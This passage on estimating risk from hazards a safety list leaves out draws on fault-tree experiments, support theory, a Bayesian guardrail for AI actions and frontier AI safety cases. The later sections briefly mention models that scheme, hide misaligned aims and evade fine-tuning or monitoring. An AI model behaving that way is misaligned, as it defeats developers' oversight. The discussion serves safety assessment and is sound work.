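The delivery vehicle has at least three possible comparison classes, none of them very good. Delivery vans use the same streets in the same weather, but their drivers slow down for leaves. Driverless taxis have no one to do that, but they are heavier and faster and carry better sensors. Warehouse robots are slow and driverless, but they work indoors, away from leaves. It makes sense to choose the class by what could cause an omission rather than by the machine's appearance. Since the engineers missed the leaves after removing the driver, the most relevant record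 is that of other machines whose operators were removed, perhaps including driverless trains and mining trucks. The class also has to include systems that performed badly and were withdrawn, since leaving them out would make K too small.

Magnus's objection to taking a general percentage from Stanford's history of science also applies here. Benjamin and colleagues partly answer it by sorting their cases by time pressure, management and technology, but the table has so few programmes that each row depends on one or two of them. For a system with no real predecessor, the assessor can only try the nearest rows and see whether the decision changes from one to another. If the delivery vehicle meets its target with a margin ratio of 9, the choice of class does not matter, but if it meets the target only with a ratio of 1, the company is relying on the vehicle's resemblance to Delta, whose designers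 had already seen that rocket's predecessor fail five times.

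## Correcting expert estimates of what a list leaves out

An operator with neither a long log nor a good comparison class has to ask experts what share of failures will come from causes not on the list. The question usually appears as a last line, "all other problems", under the listed causes. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people give that line too small a share.

### The car that would not start

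In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked college students why cars fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. One group of 93 students saw a fault tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and divided the delays among the branches. Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, did the same with trees that left out three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

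Deleting the ignition branch from the tree moves ignition faults into "other". Students with the full tree attributed 7.8 per cent of the delays to "other" and 39 per cent to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 per cent to "other", but they attributed 14 per cent.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

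| Group and branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other" should have reached | "Other" did reach | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The students in the top row answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist. They gave the battery 43.2 per cent and "other" 14 per cent. Deleting the missing branches from the full-tree answers and scaling the rest up to 100 per cent gives 43.2 and 12.8 per cent.

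Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the deletions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share and the students with the same tree moved 16 per cent. With so few mechanics, though, some of the difference may be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found that people who knew more about the subject also corrected too little, but were less biased than people who knew less.

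These figures measure whether two groups agree. Nobody compared them with a count of real breakdowns, so even the 7.8 per cent from the full tree could be too low.

A follow-up study reproduced the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore lower an expert's estimate of the total as well as the share assigned to "other". The original paper, republished as *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

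In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo replicated the experiment with professional managers, who also assigned too low a probability to "other". Asking people to think of more causes before estimating reduced the shortfall.

### Three explanations

That remedy makes sense if people underrate the missing causes because they don't come to mind. Psychologists call this availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it can be recalled or imagined. But there are at least two other explanations. One is ambiguity about where a cause belongs. A mechanic might put a corroded cable under "starting system" if the tree has that branch, and under "battery" rather than "other" if it doesn't. The other is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the major causes, which would make a small remainder a reasonable inference.

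Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations for the shortfall: availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied how credible the cover story was, and observed separately which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the estimates, and ambiguity made them worse wherever a tree's designers could not remove it. People had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the shortfall to credibility.

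If credibility had been the cause, a franker warning about gaps in the list might have been enough, but the students in 1978 had such a warning and it helped them little. Ambiguity is easier to deal with, because the delivery vehicle's engineers can decide before they ask anyone for estimates whether mud on a wet street belongs under "rain", "road type" or "other".

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People judge death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" to be more likely than death from "a natural cause", although both cover the same deaths.

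Each description A has a degree of support s(A), the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. When exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A₁ and A₂ are two separate ways for A to be true, and between them the only ways, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of a category can raise its support, and judging each part separately can raise it further. Naming them may remind people of possibilities they had neglected, or may just make familiar ones more vivid.

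A catch-all is a category that nobody has opened. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, write its support as a discounted sum,

s(not A) = w × [s(B) + s(C) + …]

where w is usually less than 1. Suppose an investigator sees support of 6 for worn brakes as the cause of a long stop, and support of 1 for each of five other causes. Judged one by one, the five together get 5/11, or 45 per cent. If the form offers only "worn brakes" and "something else", and w is 0.4, their combined support drops to 2 and they get 2/8, or 25 per cent. The investigator has learned nothing new about brakes in the meantime.

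The discount also seems to grow with the strength of the favourite. In an experiment that Brenner and Koehler describe, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. The five probabilities added up to more than 1, and the excess was larger when the case notes implicated every suspect more strongly. A simple model sets w = 1 − βs(A), with β greater than 0. If β is 0.1 and worn brakes have support of 6, w is 0.4, as above. With support of only 2, w would be 0.8, and the other causes would get 67 per cent instead of 71, a much smaller loss. The discount probably grows because people with a strong favourite don't bother to go through the alternatives one at a time.

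Good evidence about the listed causes may lead a safety team's experts to lower the probability they reserve for unlisted causes, even if the evidence has no bearing on them.

Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. *Auditor Probability Judgments* tested experienced staff at large international accounting firms and found that splitting a hypothesis about a client into four that were together formally equivalent to it more than doubled its judged likelihood.

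### The rest of the world

Search-and-rescue planners have to estimate the probability of a catch-all. They divide the search area into segments and assign a probability that the lost person is in each segment, and another for the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. In *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), 32 experienced searchers trained in this method estimated these probabilities for a fictional deer hunter missing in the forests of Nova Scotia. On average, they gave the rest of the world a probability of 17 per cent.

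Hill then asked half of them to judge, one at a time, five ways the hunter could have left the area. These 16 planners had first put the probability for the rest of the world at 19 per cent, but their five separate probabilities added up to 72 per cent on average. When Hill asked again for a single figure, they gave 22 per cent. The other 16 judged the five segments inside the search area, and afterwards they lowered their probability for the rest of the world from 16 per cent to 14.

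Since the hunter was fictional, there is no correct answer to compare these with. The 72 per cent is almost certainly inflated, because the segments inside the area added up to 107 per cent. Dividing 72 by the sum of 72 and 107 treats both sides alike and gives 40 per cent, but this is only a rough guide because the two sums come from different people. Adding up separate estimates for each unlisted cause will give too high a total, while asking for a single figure will probably give one that is too low.

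The choice affects what the planners do next. Suppose searchers cover the whole area, with a 70 per cent chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and find nobody. If the planners had given the rest of the world a probability of 17 per cent, Bayes' theorem raises it to 41 per cent, so they still think he is probably inside the area. If they had started at 40 per cent, it rises to 69 per cent, and they would look elsewhere. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often occur because the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

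Hill suggests that planners itemise the rest of the world before they turn to the segments. But that could lead them to abandon the original area too early, since searchers often miss people on the first pass. As a compromise, half the planners could itemise the rest of the world and the other half could itemise the segments.

### A procedure for the vehicle's operator

The findings above suggest four steps, taken in order. Each step has some support, but the combination is a proposal, so an operator should treat its output as rough.

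Before showing the experts any list, the operator should ask them how often, in a million emergencies, the vehicle will fail to stop in time for any reason. People who saw a shortened fault tree gave lower estimates of this kind of total, so an expert who has just read a list of eight entries is a worse judge of it. Some experts will know how often similar systems have failed. For example, Slovic and colleagues mention that about 1 new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, though engineers typically don't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. The operator can later use the experts' total in Everett and Dezfuli's formula to work out the part that the known causes don't explain.

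Experts can also give a range, but the operator should expect it to be too narrow. In one study that Slovic and colleagues cite, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven contained it.

Next, people who did not write the list should try to extend it, working separately at first so that one person's ideas don't influence the others. Some should come from outside the team's circle, but Fischhoff warns in *Risk* that even the most varied experts available may share the same blind spots.

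Past oversights make useful prompts. Slovic and colleagues give several examples:

- The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls.
- At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their cables ran close together.
- Dams and levees encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose even though floods became rarer.

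Someone who considers the Browns Ferry fire might ask what could weaken the vehicle's brakes and sensors at once, and think of a cloudburst. Any condition that survives scrutiny goes on the list, and its risk is added to the known risk. The people extending the list should keep new entries about as broad as the old ones, because splitting a cause in two makes it look more important.

The third step is to repeat the 1978 experiment on the operator's own experts. The operator forms a new panel of experts who did not help write the list and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group sees the extended list and the other sees it with a few entries missing. Both estimate what share of failures belongs under "other". A panel of language models would need the same test.

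Finally, the operator scales the answer by the shortfall. The factor is

F = (O + R) / S

where O is the share that the full-list group gives to "other", R is the share it gives to the entries missing from the shorter list, and S is the share that the short-list group gives to "other". Suppose O is 4 per cent, R is 20 and S is 10. F is then 2.4, and the corrected share for unlisted causes is 2.4 × 4, or 9.6 per cent. If the experts put the total at 10 failures per million emergencies, about one of those 10 should come from causes not on the list. To turn this into an unlisted risk per hour, the operator still needs to know how often emergencies occur and how often a failure injures somebody.

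Multiplying a large share by F can give more than 100 per cent. The operator can avoid this by scaling the odds (the share divided by the remainder) instead. In this example the odds are too low by a factor of 2.8, and the corrected share is 10.6 per cent, close enough to 9.6 per cent that the difference doesn't matter.

In the 1978 data, F was 3.3 for the students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, 2.7 for those whose tree lacked the other three, and 2.1 for the mechanics. The operator shouldn't apply any of these values to its own experts. Since F changed with the choice of branches even among students, the operator would be wise to try several deletions and use the range of values they give.

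### Causes nobody can generate

The correction assumes that experts underrate the causes nobody has listed in the same proportion as the ones the operator has hidden from them, which is hard to check. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they gave "other" too little because the diagram left the ignition system out, and a good prompt could have fixed that. F measures this kind of forgetting. A panel with an excellent memory could score an F of 1, which means no correction, and still know nothing about the ninth attribute.

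Asking people to generate more causes has the same limit. According to Slovic and colleagues, farmers were using the pesticide DDT widely before scientists had considered its side effects. People at a workshop held at that time probably couldn't have identified those effects by trying harder. Fischhoff makes a similar point about checklists, which help experts use everything they know but don't give them new knowledge.

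The support theory experiments also involved alternatives that people could name, such as the other four suspects in a murder. People gave those alternatives less weight when they were grouped into a catch-all, but could correct this by considering each suspect in turn. An expert can't do the same for an alternative nobody has conceived. At most, the expert can allow for it based on a general suspicion that something is missing, and multiplying that allowance by 2.4 adds no information about what is missing.

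For such causes, the estimate of the total matters most, provided it comes from counted failures, like the 1 dam in 300, and not from another attempt to imagine what could fail.

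## Using the reserve in a safety argument

The vehicle's engineers can use logs, accident records or expert panels to put a figure on what a list leaves out. They still have to combine that figure with their proof, which covers only the listed conditions.

Every hour of driving either stays within the list or meets at least one condition that is not on it. Let r be the probability of meeting one, which is the encounter rate. Let e be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows in an hour within the list, and q the highest probability of harm in an hour that meets an unlisted condition. Adding up the two kinds of hour gives

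P(harm) = P(listed)P(harm|listed) + P(unlisted)P(harm|unlisted)

and therefore

P(harm) ≤ (1 − r)e + rq

Suppose the engineers add failure rates for the brakes and sensors to their proof, and show that the probability of an injury is at most 1 in a million per hour, so e is 0.000001. They set r to 0.0015, the Good–Turing estimate from the fleet's log. They have no figure for q, so they try three values. The table gives the bound in injuries per million hours.

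| Harm per encounter (q) | e = 1 in a million | e = 1 in 10 million | Perfect proof (e = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1,501 | 1,500.1 | 1,500 |

If the engineers know only how often the vehicle meets unlisted conditions, they can claim no more than the limit in the bottom row. That limit is one injury in about 666 hours, even though the vehicle has a proof of one in a million.

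Using the omission probability in place of r is an easy mistake. For the earlier list with 200 possible omissions, it would overstate the unlisted term by a factor of about a million.

### When a tighter proof stops helping

If one encounter in 1,000 injures someone, making the proof ten times tighter lowers the bound from 2.5 to 1.6, a useful reduction. If one in 100 injures someone, the same improvement lowers the bound only from 16.0 to 15.1, and no proof about the listed conditions can bring it below 15. The terms for listed and unlisted conditions are equal when q is about 1 in 1,500. At higher values of q, unlisted conditions account for most of the bound, and the engineers gain more by reducing r or q than by tightening the proof.

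They can reduce r by proving a weaker result that covers more conditions. Suppose a proof that allows for any friction down to 0.2 halves r but doubles e because its assumptions are cruder. With q at 0.01, the bound still falls from 16.0 to 9.5 per million hours.

The engineers can reduce q without knowing what the unlisted conditions are. For example, a lower top speed helps with many of them. The engineers can also argue that q is small from the circumstances in which harm occurs. Suppose somebody steps out close in front of the vehicle once in 500 hours. Even if the vehicle never stops in time under unlisted conditions, and every such failure causes an injury, q is only 0.002 and the bound is 4.0. This argument assumes that the vehicle can injure people only in such emergencies, and that emergencies are no more frequent under unlisted conditions. A street festival breaks the second assumption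 because it brings strange surfaces together with crowds, which make emergencies more frequent.

The operator's target of one injury per 100 million hours is much harder to reach. With r at 0.0015, q would have to be below about 1 in 150,000, even with a perfect proof. If q is 0.001 instead, r has to fall to 1 in 100,000. Under the model of new types that the operator fitted to its log, that takes about 8 million hours, or about 270 years for a fleet of ten. Meeting the target therefore depends mainly on limiting the harm per encounter, because the operator can't drive enough hours to lower r that far.

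NASA's margins give a rough check on q. With a known risk of 1 per million hours and a K of 5, the reserve is 4 per million, which matches rq if one encounter in 375 ends in injury. The highest ratio in NASA's table, based on the early Soyuz and Molniya rockets, corresponds to one in 167. An engineer who sets q at 0.01 therefore allows for more missed risk, relative to the known risk, than NASA does for any system in the table. That may be right for a vehicle with a very tight proof, but the engineer should explain why.

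The comparison fails when the engineers tighten the proof, because a margin proportional to the known risk shrinks with e while rq stays the same. If the proof covers only listed conditions, rq is the better guide.

### A bound that depends on the true theory's prior

A guarantee can also depend on a list of theories about the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm might be too high. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail keeps a list of theories, updates their probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and uses them to estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory.

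They compare this to a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is correct. A vote could go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. The committee could stay safe by always deferring to whoever predicts the most harm, but then a single crank could block everything. Weighting each warning by the probability of the theory behind it avoids that problem but has a drawback of its own.

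Let pᵢ be the current probability of theory i and hᵢ the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. Let p* and h* be the same quantities for the true theory. Since the true theory is on the list, p*h* can't exceed the largest pᵢhᵢ. Dividing by p* would give a limit on h*, but nobody knows p*. Bengio and colleagues get round this with a result about how far evidence can mislead. If π is the prior of the true theory, the probability that p* ever falls below δπ is at most δ, for any δ that the designer chooses. (The quantity 1/p* behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from, so it has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ.) With probability at least 1 − δ, then, at every step

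h* ≤ max(pᵢhᵢ) / (δπ)

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the true theory started with a prior of 0.01. The guardrail then has to divide by 0.0005, which multiplies every weighted probability of harm by 2,000. A single theory with a current probability of 1 in 1,000, under which harm has a probability of 0.5, is enough to raise the limit to 1, where it is uninformative. Bengio and colleagues point out that the limit can be far above 1.

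Adding theories to the list raises the chance that the true one is among them, but leaves less prior probability for each. Reserving a large share for the catch-all hypothesis also leaves less for each listed theory.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a stronger version that avoids the division. The guardrail ranks the theories by current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest prediction of harm among the theories it keeps. If α is smaller than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those kept. A lower prior π therefore requires a smaller α, which makes the guardrail keep more theories and take the highest prediction from a larger set.

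They tested the guardrails on a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward sets off an explosion. The game had 1,024 possible settings, all equally probable at the start. With δ at 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The true setting was always one of the 1,024, so the experiment did not test an incomplete list.

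If the true theory is missing, π is zero and neither theorem applies. In the simplest case, where the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the probabilities concentrate on the listed theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories can still be wrong about harm. Suppose every theory on the vehicle's list derives friction from road type, rain and temperature. Leaves affect only one hour in 2,000, so the theory that fits the log best will be one that predicts the other 1,999 well. As the hours accumulate, the guardrail assigns that theory a probability close to one and approves full speed on the leaves.

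One could add a reserve here as well. If c is the probability that the true theory is missing and b is the upper limit on the probability of harm when it is present, the probability of harm from an action is at most (1 − c)b + c, assuming that harm is certain when the theory is missing. But c is a catch-all probability, and nobody has the likelihood needed to update it. It also differs from r because an unlisted road condition affects only the hours in which the vehicle meets it, whereas a missing theory can affect every decision the guardrail makes.

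One possible way out, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem, is to derive bounds from partial theories, so that no single theory has to be right about everything. For example, the partial theory "friction is at least 0.2, whatever is on the road" can be true even if nobody has thought of leaves.

### Deciding without a complete list

Some decisions would be the same whatever the list leaves out, but the traditional aim in nuclear waste disposal was to leave out nothing important. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) describes a systematic search for relevant factors and scenarios as a way to assure regulators "that nothing important has been forgotten". Tosoni, Salo and colleagues (2019), in *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories*, instead propose judging a set of scenarios by whether it is enough to determine whether a repository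 is safe.

In their slides *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis*, Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2019) calculate a lower and an upper bound on a repository's risk, which they define as the probability that the radiation dose exceeds a reference threshold. They distinguish three outcomes. The repository is safe if both bounds lie below the permitted risk and unsafe if both lie above it, and in either case the scenarios are good enough. If the permitted risk lies between the bounds, the analysts need more information.

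To get the bounds, the analysts draw a network of the factors that affect the dose and give each a range of probabilities. Where experts disagree, the range includes every weighted average of their opinions. Where the probabilities come from computer simulations, the range's width depends on the number of simulations. An optimisation program then finds the lowest and highest risk consistent with all the ranges.

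The example in the slides, a near-surface repository, shows how wide the resulting range can be. It illustrates the method and is not an actual safety assessment. The initial range for the risk was 0.03 to 99 per cent. After further simulations, which an algorithm chose for their usefulness, it was 3.3 to 86 per cent. The range had narrowed by only a sixth, but that would be enough for some decisions. A regulator who tolerated a risk of at most 1 per cent could not have reached a decision from the first range, but could have rejected the repository on the second.

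According to *Defence of doctoral thesis in the field of systems and operations research*, Aalto University's announcement of Tosoni's later dissertation, the Finnish and European nuclear waste community has traditionally relied on "what-if" scenarios without probabilities. These scenarios can't produce such a range.

For the delivery vehicle, suppose a regulator permits one injury per 10,000 hours during a trial. The engineers take a pessimistic r of 0.0025, two typical errors above the estimate, and are confident that q is no higher than 0.01. The bound is then 26 injuries per million hours, well under the 100 the regulator permits, so they can start the trial even though everybody knows the list is incomplete. The same figures can't show whether the vehicle meets the operator's own target of one injury per 100 million hours.

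A verdict of "unsafe" usually depends less on the list being complete than a verdict of "safe" does. If the vehicle already injures too many people in ordinary rain, finding another hazard won't make it safe. The exception is when the list leaves out something that would lower the estimated risk.

The criterion does not account for factors missing from the network. These factors do not widen the bounds, so the bounds can be narrow but wrong. The remedy is to add rq to the upper bound before comparing it with the permitted risk. If the enlarged range still falls on one side of the permitted risk, omissions of the size the analysts allowed for would not change the decision.

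### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how confident anyone can be in such an argument. They assessed an argument that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method. Users of this method build the argument in logically valid steps, search for defeaters (doubts that would undermine a step if correct), and then decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain.

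In one hypothetical example, a developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It supports this with three smaller claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the model goes offline one day after that. The days add up to seven, but the conclusion follows only if the list is complete and nothing else takes time. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay, so that a reviewer can challenge an assumption that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

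Their checklist of defeaters calls for this throughout. The first entry gives the example of adding explicit "completeness claims" wherever a step assumes that the list of relevant cases is complete. Later entries, under completeness uncertainty, cover interactions with other systems, unintended side effects, and safety cases whose assumptions contradict each other. Another suggestion is to include at least one threat that the literature doesn't discuss, which at least makes someone look for threats beyond the published ones. The entry on unknown unknowns is weaker. Its model answer is to point out the limits of the evidence and draw up a monitoring plan, and a developer can do both without learning what is missing.

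Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to attack the case, since developers have an interest in finding their own system safe. They cite a missile-defence system that outside reviewers discovered could launch by accident. One of the reviewers said it helped that the team had no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe.

A panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replaced human experts in assigning probabilities to defeaters. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates, saw a summary of everyone's answers, and revised their estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if they roughly agreed. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. The panel's forecasts also tended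 to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed, though the evidence was borderline.

The panel then judged eight defeaters of the cyberattack argument. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 per cent, including 69 per cent for the possibility that serious attacks stay undisclosed. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that models scheme and get round their fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

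Barrett and colleagues value this repeatability, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because fifty copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge. The final average also gives more weight to copies that barely changed their estimates between rounds, whether they had better knowledge or just failed to update. More importantly for a completeness claim, the panel judged only doubts that someone had already written down.

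Their most useful result is a piece of arithmetic. The seven-day argument has seven components: three links from evidence to a claim, a side-claim for each link, and the side-claim that joins the three claims together. If they are independent and each has probability p, the whole argument has probability p⁷. For 95 per cent confidence overall, p must be 0.95 to the power 1/7, or about 99.3 per cent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and gives almost the same answer, because 5 per cent shared among seven components leaves about 0.7 per cent each. (Barrett and colleagues say that this method also assumes independence. It doesn't, since the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances.)

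Few people could justify 99.3 per cent confidence that executives will switch off a profitable model within a day. This example is also only a fragment of a safety argument, and with 100 components, each would need about 99.95 per cent confidence.

Suppose the argument has an eighth component, the claim that it has left out nothing relevant. If a reviewer has 90 per cent confidence in that claim, the overall figure drops from 95 to about 86 per cent. Extra testing of the other seven components could raise it only to 90 per cent, even if it made them certain. A tighter proof was limited in the same way for the vehicle.

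The arithmetic also gives developers an incentive to leave out the completeness claim, because stating it lowers the calculated confidence. The lower figure is more accurate, since the argument depends on completeness whether or not anyone writes the claim down. Barrett and colleagues note that thorough cases tend to score worse, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments to compensate. An assessor comparing two cases should first check that both state their completeness claims.

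Confidence in a safety case also differs from the probability of harm. Suppose the argument has a 0.95 probability of being right, and the chance of a disaster is negligible if it is right and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. The total chance is then about 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. This is the vehicle's formula with a reserve of 5 per cent, and the result again depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about developers who rely on monitoring to catch new kinds of attack. Nobody can be sure that the monitoring will recognise an unknown attack, or assess the risk of missing it without knowing what it is. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest putting more weight on resilience, which in the formula means a smaller q.

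### Must an AI safety case list every hazard?

Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about how much a developer should expect from a list of hazards. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that traditional safety cases rely on listing every hazard before the system operates, and that this is "infeasible" for AI. Developers discover what a model can do after training it. Its behaviour changes with prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and a supplier may update it without telling those who built products on it. Lee and colleagues see a shift "from completeness to adaptability", in which people trust a safety argument because it is revised as new risks are discovered.

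Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want AI developers to follow established safety engineering more closely. Safety engineers define the system and its context, identify hazards, remove or reduce each one, and record the remaining risk and who accepts it. They keep a hazard log from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues complain that much work on AI safety cases starts at deployment, with tests that find nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

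The two positions conflict less than they appear to, and a developer could accept both. Feakins and colleagues ask for completeness as a search, meaning that the search is systematic and recorded. They don't promise that it will find everything, and they admit it is unclear which hazardous events a developer of frontier AI should identify. Lee and colleagues deny that anyone can achieve completeness about the world before operation.

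Lee and colleagues, though, draw too sharp a historical contrast between nuclear reactors and AI systems. Nuclear engineers named completeness uncertainty because they couldn't list every hazard of a reactor either. AI systems probably make the problem worse, since a model can acquire abilities nobody specified. That calls for a larger reserve, but the hazards still have to be listed.

An adaptable argument that improves after each discovery also has a drawback, which is that it protects people from the second accident of a kind but not the first. That is acceptable only if the first accident is minor, such as a dented parcel, rather than catastrophic. Until the first discovery, the developer relies on whatever reserve it set aside for unlisted hazards and on limits to the harm those hazards can do. Adaptation is also not yet common practice. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed,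 at most about a tenth connected safety claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do with the results.

The example that Feakins and colleagues work through shows the weak point in the traditional approach. Its top-level goal is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument supports this goal by showing that two hazardous events are controlled: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers'. Feakins and colleagues chose these two as illustrations, but a list of 20 would leave the same gap, because controlling every identified hazard implies the goal is met only if no unidentified hazard could cause a catastrophe. The argument should include that condition as a separate claim.

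The "residual risk" in a hazard log covers what remains of known hazards, so it does not fill this gap. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that reduced scheming in a model from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A developer who accepts the remainder has accepted part of a known hazard, which belongs in e. Unlisted hazards need a separate entry, with their own r and q.

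Even so, the log is worth keeping because it helps in setting the reserve. Without a record of what a team considered, nobody can count how often its lists turn out to be incomplete.

### Wording the claim

How complete a list of hazardous conditions must be to support a safety claim depends on how the claim is worded. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, with little confidence, or claim with more confidence that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. They also report advice from Bloomfield and Rushby that anyone who wants to establish a probability should make it part of the claim and argue for it there. That is good advice for a reserve, because the developer then has to support the number with evidence, which a caveat in an appendix would not require.

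Lee and colleagues offer sample wordings that limit the claim instead. One says a system is safe with text-only inputs from internal sources and authorised employees as users. Another says it is safe "so long as it operates within a validated failure envelope" and moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left. Such limits are useful, but they don't remove the need for completeness. The October street was within every limit the engineers had stated. A claim about an envelope also depends on the detector, which has to detect departures that nobody specified in advance.

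For the delivery vehicle, an honest claim might read as follows:

> We estimate that a vehicle injures somebody in at most 16 of every million hours. This estimate covers ordinary deliveries between February and early June, on the streets where the fleet logged its hours, with the present brakes, software and top speed. Listed conditions account for 1 of the 16, and a proof supports that figure. The other 15 are a reserve for unlisted conditions. Based on the log, we expect a vehicle to meet an unlisted condition in 1.5 of every 1,000 hours, and we assume that at most 1 in 100 of those hours ends in an injury. Two of our engineers chose the 1 in 100 figure, and no data support it yet.

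The claim includes the months because the log does not cover October. It lists the brakes, software and speed so that readers know which changes would make the figures out of date. It uses the word "estimate" because r could easily be a third higher or lower.

The claim should also say in what sense the list is complete. The engineers have checked every combination of eight attributes, so the list covers every condition those attributes can describe, but it may omit hazardous conditions they can't describe. The claim should also state what the log records, because the reserve covers only unlisted causes that appear in the log.

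An assessor can use such a claim because it shows that the vehicle misses the operator's own target of one injury per 100 million hours by a factor of 1,600, and that most of the shortfall comes from a number that two engineers chose. An operator may prefer to publish the shorter and more reassuring claim that the vehicle is "safe within its operational design domain".

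## Revising the reserve after a surprise

Suppose the operator publishes the longer claim in summer, and in October its vehicles start sliding on wet leaves. One engineer wants to lower the reserve, because wet leaves are now on the list and there is one fewer unknown condition. Another wants to raise it, because a search that missed something so ordinary has probably missed other things.

### Splitting the catch-all

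The accident inquiry is the simpler case. The investigators started with priors of 0.6 for worn brakes, 0.3 for overloading and 0.1 for the catch-all. Standard Bayesian updating cannot add leaves to the list of named causes, because it only redistributes probability among existing hypotheses.

Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" adds a second rule for this purpose. The rule splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, divides the old catch-all's prior between them, and leaves the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. If the investigators move 0.04 of the catch-all's 0.10 to the leaves hypothesis, 0.06 remains. They can then work out how well each cause predicted a stop of 7.8 to 8.0 metres, using y for the unknown likelihood under the remaining catch-all.

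| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Overloading | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Wet leaves | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Remaining catch-all | 0.06 | y | 0.06y |

Among the three named causes, leaves now have a probability of 75 per cent and worn brakes 25 per cent, down from 98 per cent before anyone thought of leaves. Worn brakes are still 40 times as probable as overloading.

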